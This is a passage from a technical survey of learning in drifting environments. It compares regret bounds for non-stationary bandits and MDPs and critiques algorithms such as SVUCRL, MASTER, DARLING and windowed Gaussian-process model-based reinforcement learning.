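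A learner that sees the reward of every arm in each round doesn't need such checks. Its regret can stay constant as T grows if the number of switches and the total variance of the rewards stay constant. Under gradual drift, however, the same paper shows that even this learner's regret must grow at least as fast as T^(1/3). *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) determines the best possible regret for every combination of a variance budget and a variation budget, up to one logarithmic factor. Low variance reduces the number of samples needed to estimate rewards, but a bandit learner still has to monitor arms that may improve while it isn't using them.

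For episodic MDPs, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli give the first lower bound in terms of L, in *DARLING*. Over K episodes, it is of order

√(S·A·H³·L·K).

In each constant stretch, the learner must find one favourable combination of state, action and step within the episode. It can wait in a starting state before moving through a tree of choices, so there are about S·A·H combinations. The right one improves the reward for much of the episode, so the loss from missing it is multiplied by H. The proof compares pairs of worlds that differ in a single stretch. In one world the favourable combination is fixed, and in the other it is the one the learner visits least. The learner observes that combination too rarely to tell the two worlds apart, so it must do badly in at least one of them.

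The paper writes T for the number of episodes. With T as the number of steps, K = T/H and the bound becomes H·√(S·A·L·T).

The algorithm DARLING reaches this order under two conditions. The changes must be far enough apart to detect, and a learner that probes at random must reach every state with some minimum probability at each step. The worlds in the lower-bound proof violate the second condition because they contain absorbing states, which the learner can never leave. The two bounds therefore match in order but hold for different classes of worlds, and it remains open whether a learner could do better in worlds that satisfy both conditions.

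### The bounds side by side

The table gives all bounds in steps and omits constant and logarithmic factors. It also omits T when listing what the algorithms need to know. MASTER (by Wei and Luo) and DARLING restart when they detect a change, as the next section explains.

| World and measure | Algorithm | Regret over T steps | Must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, V | Rexp3 | A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | V |
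| | *lower bound* | A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | |
| Average reward, L | Restarted UCRL2 | D·S·A^(1/2)·L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | L |
| | SW-UCRL | D^(2/3)·S^(2/3)·A^(1/3)·L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | L and D |
| Average reward, V | Variation-aware UCRL | D·S·A^(1/2)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | variation in each block |
| | SWUCRL2-CW | D·S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·V^(1/4)·T^(3/4) | V |
| | *lower bound* | D^(2/3)·S^(1/3)·A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | |
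| Episodic, V | KeRNS | H^(4/3)·S·A^(1/2)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | V |
| | RestartQ-UCB | H·S^(1/3)·A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | V |
| | MASTER | H^(5/3)·S^(1/3)·A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | nothing |
| | *lower bound* | H^(2/3)·S^(1/3)·A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | |
| Episodic, L | MASTER | H²·√(S·A·L·T) | nothing |
| | DARLING | H·√(S·A·L·T) | nothing, but see the two conditions above |
| | *lower bound* | H·√(S·A·L·T) | |

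The exponents of V and T are settled for bandits and episodic tasks. The power of H remains open in the episodic case, where the gap of H^(1/3) is a factor of 2.7 for H = 20.

The gap is wider for average reward. With 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound for Variation-aware UCRL is 68 times the lower bound, ignoring constants. Boone and Zhang have closed the corresponding gap for fixed environments. The two algorithms whose bounds depend on the number of changes, L, are also far from the best rate the lower bound allows. Their regret bounds grow as L^(1/3)·T^(2/3), while applying the fixed-environment lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues to each stretch between changes gives only √(D·S·A·L·T). For nine changes in a million steps, L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is about 20,800 and √(L·T) is 3,000. Part of this difference comes from forgetting on a fixed schedule, which Mendelson showed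 increases the regret of sliding-window methods in bandits.

### Drift that never stops

All these rates assume a total budget. Many real environments have no such limit, because they keep changing for as long as the learner runs. If the world may move by v at every step, then V = v·T and the lower bound for bandits becomes

(A·v)^(1/3)·T.

Regret is then linear, and the loss per step never falls below order (A·v)^(1/3). With windows or restarts, halving the loss requires drift eight times slower, as shown in the section on forgetting. The lower bound shows that no other method can improve the exponent of 1/3 in the worst case.

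For two arms and v = 0.00001, the opponent described above forces a loss of at least 0.0028 per step. If the drift is 1,000 times slower, this lower bound is only 10 times smaller, at 0.00028. More data do not reduce it, because older observations describe an environment that has since changed. For MDPs with average reward, the lower bound is of order D^(2/3)·(S·A·v)^(1/3), so multiplying the diameter D by eight multiplies the bound by four.

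The opponent in the proof uses sudden jumps, but the same lower bound holds for gradual drift. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) proves a lower bound of order A^(1/3)·δ^(1/3)·T for rates that move by at most about δ per step. Smoother drift is easier, and the paper measures smoothness by a number β, where β = 1 limits only the speed of drift and β = 2 also limits how fast the speed changes. The exponent of T in the lower bound is (β + 1)/(2β + 1), which falls from 2/3 for β = 1 to 3/5 for β = 2 and approaches 1/2, its value in a fixed environment, as β grows.

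Random drift can be much less harmful than the worst case. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Auto-Regressive Temporal Dependency* (2022) studies arms whose mean rewards take a random step of typical size σ in every round and are then multiplied by a factor α. The loss per round again never reaches zero, but the proven lower bound is of order A·α²·σ². This loss comes from rounds when the two best arms are so close that the next random step may swap them. For two arms with σ = 0.01 and α near 1, the bound is about 0.0002, while the worst-case rate for the same amount of movement is above 0.2. Random steps partly cancel, but V includes each one in full, so an estimate of v from a noisy environment may greatly overstate the regret that drift makes unavoidable.

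### Whether low-rank drift escapes the worst case

A learner might do better if the drift has a known structure. In a linear bandit, for example, d shared parameters determine the mean rewards of all arms. *Hedging the Drift* (2019) proves a lower bound of order d^(2/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for this case. Sharing parameters removes the dependence on the number of arms, but the exponent of T is still 2/3.

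Dam, in *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2025, aims to lower the exponent itself. It assumes that a few common causes drive most of the drift. Rain, for example, slows traffic on many roads at once. If one writes the transition probabilities as a table with a row for every state-action pair and a column for every next state, the change in the table at step t is

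u₁(t)·v₁·w₁ + … + u_R(t)·v_R·w_R + shocks.

Each of the R causes has a fixed pattern v over the state-action pairs it affects and a fixed pattern w over the next states that gain or lose probability. Only its strength u(t) varies over time, so the drift is low-rank. The shocks are rare local changes that account for at most a fraction q of the transition budget V_p.

The algorithm, SVUCRL (structured variation UCRL), extends UCRL2.

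1. It averages all past observations, as UCRL2 does, and records how its estimated table changes at each step.
2. At regular intervals, it approximates the recent changes by a few patterns (a singular value decomposition) and separates out the shocks.
3. It forecasts the strength of each cause with standard time-series methods and computes the transition probabilities this implies for the next step.
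4. It mixes this forecast with the average. The forecast gets more weight when there are few observations or when recent forecasts were accurate.
5. It builds a confidence set around the mixture. The radius allows for sampling error, for the error of the low-rank approximation, and for drift. The drift margin varies between state-action pairs and is larger where the estimates have recently changed more.
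6. It plans optimistically. A phase ends when a count doubles or after a set number of steps.

The next table gives the value of each term in the regret bound, which is their sum, for S = 5, A = 2, D = 5 and a million steps, with V_r = V_p = 5, a single cause (R = 1), q = 0.1 and phases of at most M = 1,000 steps. The values again leave out constants and logarithms.

| Term | What it covers | Value |
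|---|---|---|
| √(S·A·T) | sampling error in the rewards | 3,200 |
| D·S·√(A·T) | sampling error in the transitions | 35,400 |
| M·V_r | change in rewards since the phase began | 5,000 |
| D·M·V_p | change in transitions since the phase began | 25,000 |
| D·S·√(A·V_p) | the drift margin | 79 |
| D·q·V_p | shocks | 2.5 |
| D·√(R·T) | error of the low-rank approximation | 5,000 |

The bound also includes a term for planning error, which is of lower order if the planner is accurate enough. With phases of at most √T steps and fixed budgets, the whole bound grows as √T, the same rate as in an environment that does not drift. Dam argues that this does not contradict the lower bound of Mao and colleagues, which applies to unstructured drift.

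The assumption still allows the worst case because it does not restrict the rewards. A bandit is an MDP with one state, so its transitions never change and it satisfies the assumption with no causes. The theorem would then imply regret of order √T for every drifting bandit with a fixed budget, but the lower bound is T^(2/3). Dam quotes that lower bound for the case S = 1 but does not mention the conflict.

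The conflict remains even when the rewards are fixed. One example is a world with two actions and two states, only one of which is rewarding. From either state, the better action leads to the rewarding state with probability 1/2 + ε, and the other action does so with probability 1/2. The opponent redraws the better action at random in every block. The learner gets the same information from the next state as it would from a bandit's reward, so the two-armed lower bound applies. Every change moves the extra probability ε from one action to the other, so a single pair of fixed patterns describes all the drift, with R = 1 and no shocks. Regret must therefore grow as T^(2/3) even when the drift has the lowest possible rank.

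The proof's confidence sets rely on the false assumption that an average over all past data lies within sampling error of the current rewards. The same assumption failed for UCRL2 when the robot's tunnel silted up. The proof's terms for change cover only the current phase, but the average includes years of older data. The drift margin has a similar fault. After a million attempts at an action, one more observation can move its estimated probabilities by at most two millionths, so even a large jump looks like a long series of tiny changes. The theorem therefore does not establish a rate of √T, even for worlds that satisfy its assumption, and the paper contains no experiments.

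The single cause in the two-action world changes strength at random, so even a learner given the patterns can't predict which action will be better in the next block. If the strength followed a trend or a daily cycle, the learner could use old data to forecast the current world, and the argument behind the lower bound would no longer apply. SVUCRL makes such forecasts, but its regret bound has no term that shrinks when they are accurate.

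## Learning when the amount of drift is unknown

The window lengths, restart schedules and margins described so far all depend on V or L, and in practice both are unknown. The learner can't compute V directly from its data, because each step gives only one draw from the current probabilities, and a small change in those probabilities looks the same as random variation.

A wrong guess about V can greatly increase the loss. Suppose a learner expects V = 10 over a million steps and uses the window of 2,154 steps from the section on forgetting. If the true V is 0.1, the rough loss T/√W + V·W is about 21,800, compared with 9,300 for the window best suited to that drift. If the true V is 1,000, the learner can lose everything to stale data alone, while a window of 100 steps would limit the loss to about 200,000. But always using 100 steps would lose about 100,000 even in an environment that never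 changes.

### Tuning by trial

Cheung and colleagues' method, bandit-over-reinforcement-learning (BORL), finds its settings by trying them out. It divides the run into blocks of equal length. Before each block, a bandit algorithm picks a window length W and a margin η. SWUCRL2-CW then runs from scratch with these values until the block ends, and the bandit algorithm uses the block's total reward as feedback on its choice. Pairs that have produced more reward become more likely to be picked. The candidate values are spaced geometrically, so a few dozen pairs cover the whole range.

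In an MDP, a block's reward also depends on its starting state, which earlier picks influence, so the bandit algorithm must handle payoffs that depend on its own past choices. Its regret is also measured only against the best single pair for the whole run, so it may adapt poorly if the environment drifts slowly for a long time and then quickly.

With blocks of B steps, the bandit algorithm makes T/B picks, each worth up to B in reward. Ignoring the number of candidates, these trials lose about B·√(T/B) = √(B·T) compared with the best pair. Shorter blocks reduce this loss, but a learner that starts again every B steps can't use a window longer than B, so it loses at least about T/√B to sampling error. The two losses are equal when B = √T, and each is then T^(3/4). For a million steps, the blocks are 1,000 steps long and each loss is about 31,600.

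When V is at least 1, the trials don't worsen the rate of SWUCRL2-CW, because its regret is already of order V^(1/4)·T^(3/4). For a learner with the faster rate V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), the regret from the trials is the larger term whenever V is below T^(1/4) (about 32 for a million steps). This added regret remains even if the environment never changes, in which case ordinary regret would be of order √T, or 1,000 for a million steps.

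Mao and colleagues use the same idea in Double-Restart Q-UCB. An outer bandit algorithm chooses how often RestartQ-UCB restarts within each block. For L changes, *DARLING* lists a regret that amounts, over T steps, to the order of

(S·A)^(1/3)·H·L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + H^(3/4)·T^(3/4).

The second term is again the regret added by the trials. NS-NAC (non-stationary natural actor-critic) works in average-reward MDPs and improves its policy by gradient steps instead of planning with a model. One version also tunes its settings by trial. Its regret grows as V^(1/6)·T^(5/6), which is about 147,000 for V = 10 and a million steps, so the trials are not its main source of regret.

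### MASTER: copies of a learner at many time scales

Tuning by trial uses poor settings for whole blocks. Wei and Luo avoid this with MASTER, which restarts a learner when the rewards show that the environment has changed. MASTER can use any base learner that works well in a nearly fixed environment and meets a condition on its predictions. A round is one step of a bandit or one episode of an MDP, and its reward lies between 0 and 1.

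At the start of round t, the base learner must output an optimistic prediction f_t of the best reward. Let f*_t be the best expected reward in that round, R_t the reward received, and V_t the variation since the base learner started. As long as V_t is at most ρ(t), the following must hold with high probability:

f_t ≥ (lowest f*_τ in rounds 1 to t) − V_t

(1/t)·Σ_τ (f_τ − R_τ) ≤ ρ(t) + V_t.

Here ρ(t) is the learner's bound on its average regret after t rounds. It must be at least 1/√t and must not increase with t, while t·ρ(t) must not decrease. In a fixed environment, the inequalities express the two facts used in the regret proof for UCRL2: the prediction is at least as high as the best reward, and the reward received soon gets close to the prediction. Wei and Luo verify that seven existing algorithms for bandits and episodic MDPs satisfy the condition.

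A change can break either inequality. If the robot's tunnel silts up, the robot sees its rewards fall below the predictions. If workers repair the bridge, the best reward rises above the predictions, but a robot that no longer uses the bridge doesn't notice. MASTER therefore keeps starting fresh copies of the base learner, which explore everything again.

1. MASTER works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. In a block of 2^n rounds, one copy of the base learner covers the whole block.
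2. For each shorter length 2^m, MASTER divides the block into intervals of that length. In each interval it starts a fresh copy with probability ρ(2^n)/ρ(2^m).
3. In every round, only the shortest copy that covers the round acts and learns. The other copies pause and later resume where they stopped.
4. MASTER records U, the lowest prediction that any active copy has made in the block.
5. After each round it runs two tests. If either one fires, MASTER discards everything and begins again with a block of one round.

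*Test 1* applies when a copy of length 2^m ends. It fires if

average reward during the copy's interval ≥ U + 9·ρ̂(2^m).

*Test 2* applies after every round. If the block has lasted k rounds, the test fires if

average of (prediction − reward) since the block began ≥ 3·ρ̂(k).

In both tests, ρ̂(t) = 6·(log₂T + 1)·log(T/δ)·ρ(t). Test 1 detects improvements, such as the repaired bridge, because a fresh copy earns more than the old predictions allowed. Test 2 detects deterioration, such as the silted tunnel.

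The starting probabilities balance the regret from exploring against the delay in noticing an improvement. Take a block of 65,536 rounds and let ρ(t) be proportional to 1/√t. Ignoring constants, a copy that runs for 1,024 rounds can detect an improvement of about 1/32. Such a copy starts once every 8,192 rounds on average, so the unnoticed improvement adds about 8,192/32 = 256 to the regret. A copy that runs for 64 rounds can detect only improvements of about 1/8, but one starts every 2,048 rounds on average, so the added regret is again about 256. An unnoticed improvement therefore adds regret of about the square root of the block's length, whatever the improvement's size. However, with these probabilities, the copy that covers the whole block has to pause so often that it acts in only about 4 percent of the rounds.

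For a base learner whose regret in a fixed world is of order √T, Wei and Luo prove that MASTER's dynamic regret is of order

min(√(L·T), V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T), up to logarithms,

although MASTER knows neither L nor V. The proof cuts each block into pieces in which the world is nearly fixed. The base learner's guarantee applies to each piece, and Wei and Luo can choose the pieces after the fact because the algorithm doesn't use them. Pieces that end at each change give √(L·T). For steady drift, pieces of (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, the window length from the section on forgetting, are still nearly fixed and give V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The √(L·T) part was new even for learners that know L, except in bandits.

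### The exception for average-reward MDPs

The robot that works without interruption doesn't get the full guarantee, because ρ then depends on the diameter D. The base learner, UCRL-ACW, doubles its margin until the values of any two states in the optimistic model differ by less than twice its guess for D. If the guess is too low, the margin keeps growing even when the environment isn't drifting, and the accumulated widening causes unnecessary restarts.

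Wei and Luo give three results. If the learner knows an upper limit on the diameter, it needs neither L nor V, and its regret is of order

min(D·S·√(A·L·T), D·S^(2/3)·A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + D·S·√(A·T)).

If the learner knows L or V but not D, it can start by guessing that D is 1 and double the guess whenever it restarts more often than the known amount of drift could explain. It then achieves the part of the regret bound that depends on whichever of L or V it knows. If it knows none of the three, it has to choose its guess for D by trial, using BORL, which adds a term of order D·(S²·A)^(1/4)·T^(3/4) to the bound. Wei and Luo leave open whether a learner that knows none of these quantities can avoid the extra term.

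### Whether MASTER's tests can fire

The order of a bound leaves out constants, but MASTER's tests contain them. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculate how long a run must be before the tests can detect anything. Rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1, so no average reward can exceed U by more than 1. Since ρ(t) is at least 1/√t and no copy runs for longer than T rounds, Test 1 can fire only if

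54·(log₂T + 1)·log(T/δ) ≤ √T.

Even with the most favourable δ, this requires 1.24 billion rounds. If the quantities in the tests vary only between 0 and 0.1, it takes about 313 billion. For a two-armed bandit and the ρ that Wei and Luo propose, it takes at least 143 billion.

Gerogiannis and colleagues state the limit of 1.24 billion for both tests, but it comes from Test 1. The threshold of Test 2 is a third as high, and by the same calculation it could fire after about 80 million rounds. MASTER could therefore detect a severe deterioration sooner than an improvement, though still not in a run of ordinary length.

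Longer runs don't solve the problem, because the thresholds also rise with T. In a run of a trillion rounds, Test 1 can fire only for copies that last at least 3.7 billion rounds. The shorter copies are meant to catch large changes quickly, but none of them can trigger a restart.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also show that the proven regret bound is at least

24·(log₂T + 1)·log T·√T·(1 + 15·log T),

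which exceeds T up to about 4·10¹⁴ rounds. Until then, the bound doesn't rule out a complete loss of reward. The bounds in the section on forgetting have the same weakness. The problem with the tests is more serious because it affects what MASTER does, not only what its proof guarantees. If no test fires, MASTER just starts a longer block whenever one ends and runs fresh copies at random times. One could lower the thresholds by hand, but the proof would no longer apply.

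Simulations with piecewise-stationary bandits supported this analysis. MASTER behaved much like an algorithm that restarts at random, and methods that test directly for changes in the rewards consistently outperformed it. These methods also outperformed a random-restart method that was given advance knowledge of the drift and has regret of the best possible order.

The result about the thresholds also holds for episodic MDPs, where the numbers are worse because base learners have a larger ρ. For the Q-learning algorithm that Wei and Luo use, with 10 states, 2 actions and episodes of 5 steps, ρ(t) is about 50/√t. A copy must run more than 2,500 times as long before its test can fire, and constant factors increase this further. *DARLING* puts the minimum for episodic MDPs with finitely many states at 1.4·10¹⁹ episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues did not examine average-reward MDPs.

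Direct change detection has succeeded in bandits, where the learner can test any arm at any time. It is harder to apply in MDPs because the learner first has to reach the state where something may have changed.

*DARLING*, by the same three researchers, also disputes MASTER's proof. MASTER starts its copies at random, and the proof uses the probability that a copy starts in a given round of a block that is still running. But whether the block is still running depends on the tests, which depend on the copies, so *DARLING* concludes that the proof uses the wrong probability and that the regret bound is invalid.

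This conclusion seems too strong. Whether a block is still running in round t depends only on copies that started earlier, and the random draw for a copy that would start in round t is independent of them. The proof also conditions on whether the prediction in round t is too low. Because this can depend on which copy starts then, the step may need repair. But the objection doesn't show that MASTER's regret ever exceeds the bound.

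### DARLING: testing the model directly

MASTER tests for changes in the total reward, to which every state and action contributes. DARLING (detection augmented reinforcement learning) instead tests for changes in individual rewards and transition probabilities. It works in episodic MDPs and, like MASTER, can use different base learners.

1. In most episodes, the base learner acts and learns as usual.
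2. At regular intervals, DARLING inserts a probing episode in which it chooses every action at random. The base learner does not learn from these episodes.
3. For every combination of state, action and step within the episode, DARLING keeps a history of the rewards observed in probing episodes. For every possible next state it also keeps a history of ones and zeros, which records whether the transition led there.
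4. Whenever a history grows, a detector checks whether its mean has shifted. If it has, DARLING resets the base learner and deletes all histories at the end of the episode.

The probes are necessary because a good learner rarely takes actions that look inferior. They would let the robot notice that the bridge had improved. Keeping the probes separate from the learning also lets the base learner's own guarantee apply between restarts.

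The experiments use a detector based on a generalized likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations for a history of n observations. Either the mean was constant, or it changed once, after observation i. For each possible i, let a be the mean before the split, b the mean after it, and m the overall mean. The detector computes

i·kl(a, m) + (n − i)·kl(b, m),

where kl(x, y) = x·log(x/y) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how poorly a mean of y explains observations with a mean of x. It fires if the result reaches log(n^(3/2)/δ) for any i, where δ controls the risk of a false alarm.

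Suppose the tunnel's history holds 100 attempts with a success rate of 0.9, and the rate then jumps to 0.5. With the setting used in the experiments, δ = 1/√50,000, the detector fires after about 42 more attempts if the observed rates equal the true ones.

### How often to probe

Each probing episode can lose up to H in reward, so over K episodes a probing frequency of α costs up to α·K·H. Rare probes, however, delay detection. If a probing episode reaches each state at a given step with probability at least p, it tests a particular action there with probability at least p/A. Collecting n observations therefore takes about A·n/(p·α) episodes, and the learner may lose up to H in each of them. The best α is proportional to √(L/K), but L is unknown. DARLING replaces L with its own count of restarts and uses

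α_k = √(k·S·A·H) / (2·√K·log²K)

after k − 1 restarts. It thus probes more often as it finds more changes.

DARLING's regret matches the lower bound from the previous section if three conditions hold: the base learner is optimal in a fixed environment, random actions reach every state at each step with probability at least p, and changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect enough observations before and after each one.

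Both conditions are hard to meet. In a chain of H steps where only one of A actions leads onwards at each step, random actions reach the end with probability about A^(−H). For two actions and 20 steps, this is about one in a million. The order of the bound omits the factor 1/p, so it does not show the resulting delay.

The separation condition can also fail in less extreme worlds. With 10 states, 2 actions, episodes of 5 steps and p = 0.05, collecting 42 observations for one action takes about 1,680 probing episodes. In a run of 50,000 episodes, the formula for α_k gives one probing episode every 5,236 episodes, so the observations would take 8.8 million episodes. Probes become rarer in longer runs because α_k depends on K, so the observations fit into a single run only if it lasts about 40 billion episodes.

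DARLING also has a version for linear MDPs with d known features, where the number of states may be infinite. This version only needs to probe enough state-action pairs to cover all d directions in which the model can change. After each restart, it acts at random for some episodes and then selects the pairs it visited most often.

### What the DARLING experiments show

*DARLING* reports tests on ten benchmarks, five with small tables of states and five with linear structure, each over 50,000 episodes. DARLING collected the most reward in every piecewise-stationary test, where the average number of changes ranged from about 9 to 659. It also did well under gradual drift, which its theory does not cover. In the small-table benchmarks with drift, it beat RestartQ-UCB, which receives the variation budget in advance. One gradual benchmark is a lock with two paths that lead to different prizes,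 in which the probability that a given action leads to one of the paths slowly falls from 0.98 to 0.02.

These results may be weak evidence about change detection. *DARLING* states that the probing frequency followed the formula in the theorem. The lock has 10 states, 2 actions and episodes of 5 steps, so with natural logarithms the formula gives only ten probing episodes in the whole run. At the chosen threshold, the detector needs at least 14 observations in one history before it can fire, even if the observations switch from all zeros to all ones. If the experiment used these settings, DARLING never restarted on this benchmark. The environment changed 659 times, or every 76 episodes on average, which is far too often for ten probing episodes to track.

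Its lead on the lock would then come from the base learner, UCB-MQ, which has optimal regret in a fixed environment. The named baselines do not include UCB-MQ without probes, which is needed to measure the benefit of detection. The experiments also violate the theorem's conditions in almost all cases, so they don't test its guarantee either.

### Restarts that keep part of what was learned

MASTER and DARLING discard everything they have learned when they restart. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* changes how much a learner discards and when.

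Instead of resetting every value to the highest total reward still possible, as RestartQ-UCB does, a partial restart raises each value only as far as the drift could have raised the true one. This is at most

V_r + V_p·q/2,

where q is the largest optimal value at any later step. Suppose V_r is 0.5, V_p is 0.4 and q is 1. A value that the learner had lowered to 0.3 then rises to 1.0, while a full restart at the beginning of a five-step episode would raise it to 5. The learner therefore has much less to relearn, but it has to know the variation budgets.

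Adaptive restarts don't need the budgets. The learner first measures how many episodes it takes to settle on a policy, and uses this number as the length of a window. It then tracks the total reward in the first window (r_L), in the best window so far (r_B) and in the current one (r_C). With n windows left in the run, it restarts if

n·r_C < r_L + (n − 1)·r_B.

The right side is the reward the learner expects if it spends one window relearning and then performs as well as it ever has. Suppose it earned 100 while learning and 400 in its best window. It restarts if the current reward falls below 385 with 20 windows left, but only below 250 with two left. When much time remains, even a small drop triggers a restart, so random variation in the rewards can easily cause a needless one. The rule also can't detect an improvement in an option the learner doesn't use, because the learner's reward doesn't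 fall, so the robot would never notice the repaired bridge.

Selective restarts adjust only the values of state-action pairs on the paths that led to a possible change. The size of the adjustment comes from a rule of thumb based on the same limit as in partial restarts.

In a randomly generated world with five states, adaptive and partial restarts together reduced the dynamic regret of RestartQ-UCB by 74 percent. In a combination lock with abrupt changes, they reduced it by 45 percent. Selective restarts reduced regret by 91 percent in the lock, but they used a different base learner, RandomizedQ, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the restarts. Regret with selective restarts also began to build up after several thousand episodes. Each result comes from five runs, and none of the three methods has a proven regret bound.

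### Detection compared with scheduled forgetting

The methods differ in what makes them forget, and therefore in which changes they can miss.

| Method | What triggers forgetting | How it notices improvement in an unused option |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled restarts | elapsed time | explores again after each restart |
| BORL | elapsed time, at a rate tuned by reward | explores again in each block |
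| MASTER | rewards that contradict the predictions | fresh copies explore |
| DARLING | a shift in a probed mean | random probes |
| Adaptive restarts | a fall in total reward | does not notice |

No method can detect such improvements without incurring some extra regret. Zhang studies bandits in which one inferior arm may become the best without the learner being told, and determines the best possible trade-off between regret when nothing changes and regret after one such change. Checking the inferior arm less often adds less regret but leaves a change undetected for longer, as with the arm that may jump from 0 to 1 in the section on lower bounds. A learner that performs almost perfectly when nothing changes is therefore slow to detect an improvement.

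Detection has the clearest advantage when changes are few and large. The learner can then keep its data until the environment changes, and regret can grow as √(L·T) instead of L^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Gradual drift is harder to detect. If the tunnel's success rate falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.5, DARLING's detector needs about 620 observations spread over the decline before it fires, compared with 42 after a sudden jump of the same size. Until then, the base learner keeps averaging old and new data.

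Under steady drift, MASTER and a well-chosen schedule both have regret guarantees of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). MASTER's only advantage is that it doesn't require knowing V, and its tests can't provide that advantage in runs of realistic length. If an engineer can put a rough upper limit on V, a schedule based on that limit is the safer choice, because a window that is too short increases regret less than one that is too long.

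## Continuous systems and neural network models

Most of the algorithms so far count how often the learner has tried each action in each state. A pendulum or a car almost never returns to exactly the same angle and speed, so nearly every count would stay at zero or one, and UCRL2's confidence set would rule out almost nothing. Dividing each variable into intervals helps only when there are few variables. Ten intervals for each of 20 state and action variables would give a table with 10²⁰ cells. The learner therefore has to generalise, using an observation at one speed to predict what happens at similar speeds.

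### Gaussian processes and information gain

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Iten, Lee and colleagues model the dynamics with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here, each function maps a state and action, together written as z, to the next state. A kernel k(z, z′) sets how closely the function's values at z and z′ are related.

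From the observations, the process computes a mean prediction μ(z) for every input and a posterior standard deviation s(z), which measures the prediction's uncertainty. Suppose the kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1. After n observations at one input, s there is about 0.1/√n, so it shrinks like the confidence radius of UCRL2. These observations also reduce s at related inputs. At a neighbour with a kernel value of 0.99, s starts at 1 and cannot fall below about 0.14, however often the learner repeats the original input.

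The regret bound also needs a measure of how much there is to learn, which S and A provide for tables. For a Gaussian process, this measure is the information gain,

½·log det(I + K/σ²),

where K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs. In the example, a single observation has an information gain of 2.3. A hundred observations at the same input have a gain of only 4.6, while a hundred at unrelated inputs have a gain of 231. The maximum information gain γ is the largest gain possible with a given amount of data. It grows slowly if the kernel relates most inputs to each other, because new observations then soon become redundant.

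### How old data make a wrong model look certain

Iten and colleagues study N episodes of H steps each. (N no longer counts visits.) In episode n, the next state is f_n(z) plus Gaussian noise. The function f_n is unknown and may change between episodes, while the reward function stays fixed. The variation budget P limits the total change:

‖f_2 − f_1‖ + ‖f_3 − f_2‖ + … + ‖f_N − f_{N−1}‖ ≤ P.

The kernel defines the norm ‖ ‖, which measures both the size and the roughness of a function, so a narrow bump uses more of the budget than a broad shift of the same height. If the kernel never exceeds 1, a change of norm 0.1 alters the prediction at any input by at most 0.1.

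Suppose a command makes a motor run at speed 1, and wear reduces this speed by 0.001 per episode. The learner measures the speed once per episode, with the same noise as in the example above, and keeps all its data.

| Episodes of data | Posterior standard deviation | True error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.500 |

After 1,000 episodes, the error is more than 150 times the standard deviation. The formula for s contains the inputs but not the measured outcomes, so s would shrink just as fast if the motor had stopped responding. Iten and colleagues call this the stale-data problem. If the model used only the last 20 episodes, the standard deviation would stay at 0.022 and the error at about 0.01, so the standard deviation would again be a fair guide to the error.

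### The corrected error bound

For a fixed system, a standard result limits the error of a Gaussian process to a multiple β of s(z). Iten and colleagues adapt a bound from research on drifting bandits that adds a term for drift. Let W be the memory length, which is the number of episodes whose data the learner keeps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for each state variable, in every episode n and at every input:

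|f_n(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·s(z) + ξ·(total change of f during the remembered episodes).

The multiplier β depends on the largest possible norm of f, the noise and √γ. More data reduce the uncertainty term by lowering s(z), but increase the drift term because a longer memory contains more change and ξ grows as √(W·γ).

The constants are again very conservative. For the motor with 20 episodes of data, δ = 0.05 and a norm of at most 1, the uncertainty term is about 0.03 and the drift term is about 35, while the true error is 0.01. The bound is therefore too loose to use as an error margin for a real motor.

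Errors in the predicted states lead to errors in a policy's return, which is its expected total reward in an episode. Iten and colleagues show that the predicted return differs from the true one by at most λ times the posterior standard deviations along the trajectory, plus a penalty for drift. The planner can leave out the drift penalty because it is the same for every policy. Unlike Variation-aware UCRL, a learner that plans this way needs an estimate of the drift only to choose W.

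### R-OMBRL and SW-OMBRL

Both algorithms are forms of optimistic model-based reinforcement learning (OMBRL). They repeat four steps in every episode.

1. *Forget.* R-OMBRL, the version with resets, empties its data buffer every W episodes. SW-OMBRL, the version with a sliding window, deletes data older than W episodes.
2. *Act.* The learner runs its current policy for one episode and adds the observed transitions to the buffer.
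3. *Refit.* It fits the model to the data in the buffer.
4. *Plan.* It chooses the policy with the highest sum of predicted return and λ times the accumulated posterior standard deviation.

The second term in step 4 rewards the learner for visiting states and trying actions that the model predicts poorly. Unlike UCRL2, these algorithms plan with the mean prediction and add optimism as a bonus.

With either way of forgetting, the dynamic regret over N episodes is at most of order

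N·√(γ³/W) + γ·W^(3/2)·P, up to logarithms and factors for the length of the episodes,

where γ is now the maximum information gain from W episodes.

### How long the memory should be

Ignoring γ, the bound is N/√W + W^(3/2)·P. This is the same balance as in Touati and Vincent's bound for linear MDPs, and here the extra factor of √W in the drift term comes from ξ. The two terms are equal when W² = N/P, so the best memory length is

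W = (N/P)^(1/2),

and each term is then P^(1/4)·N^(3/4).

The next table applies the formula to 10,000 episodes with a budget of P = 16. If the regret per episode is at most 1, the total regret cannot exceed 10,000.

| Memory W | Sampling error | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 episodes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
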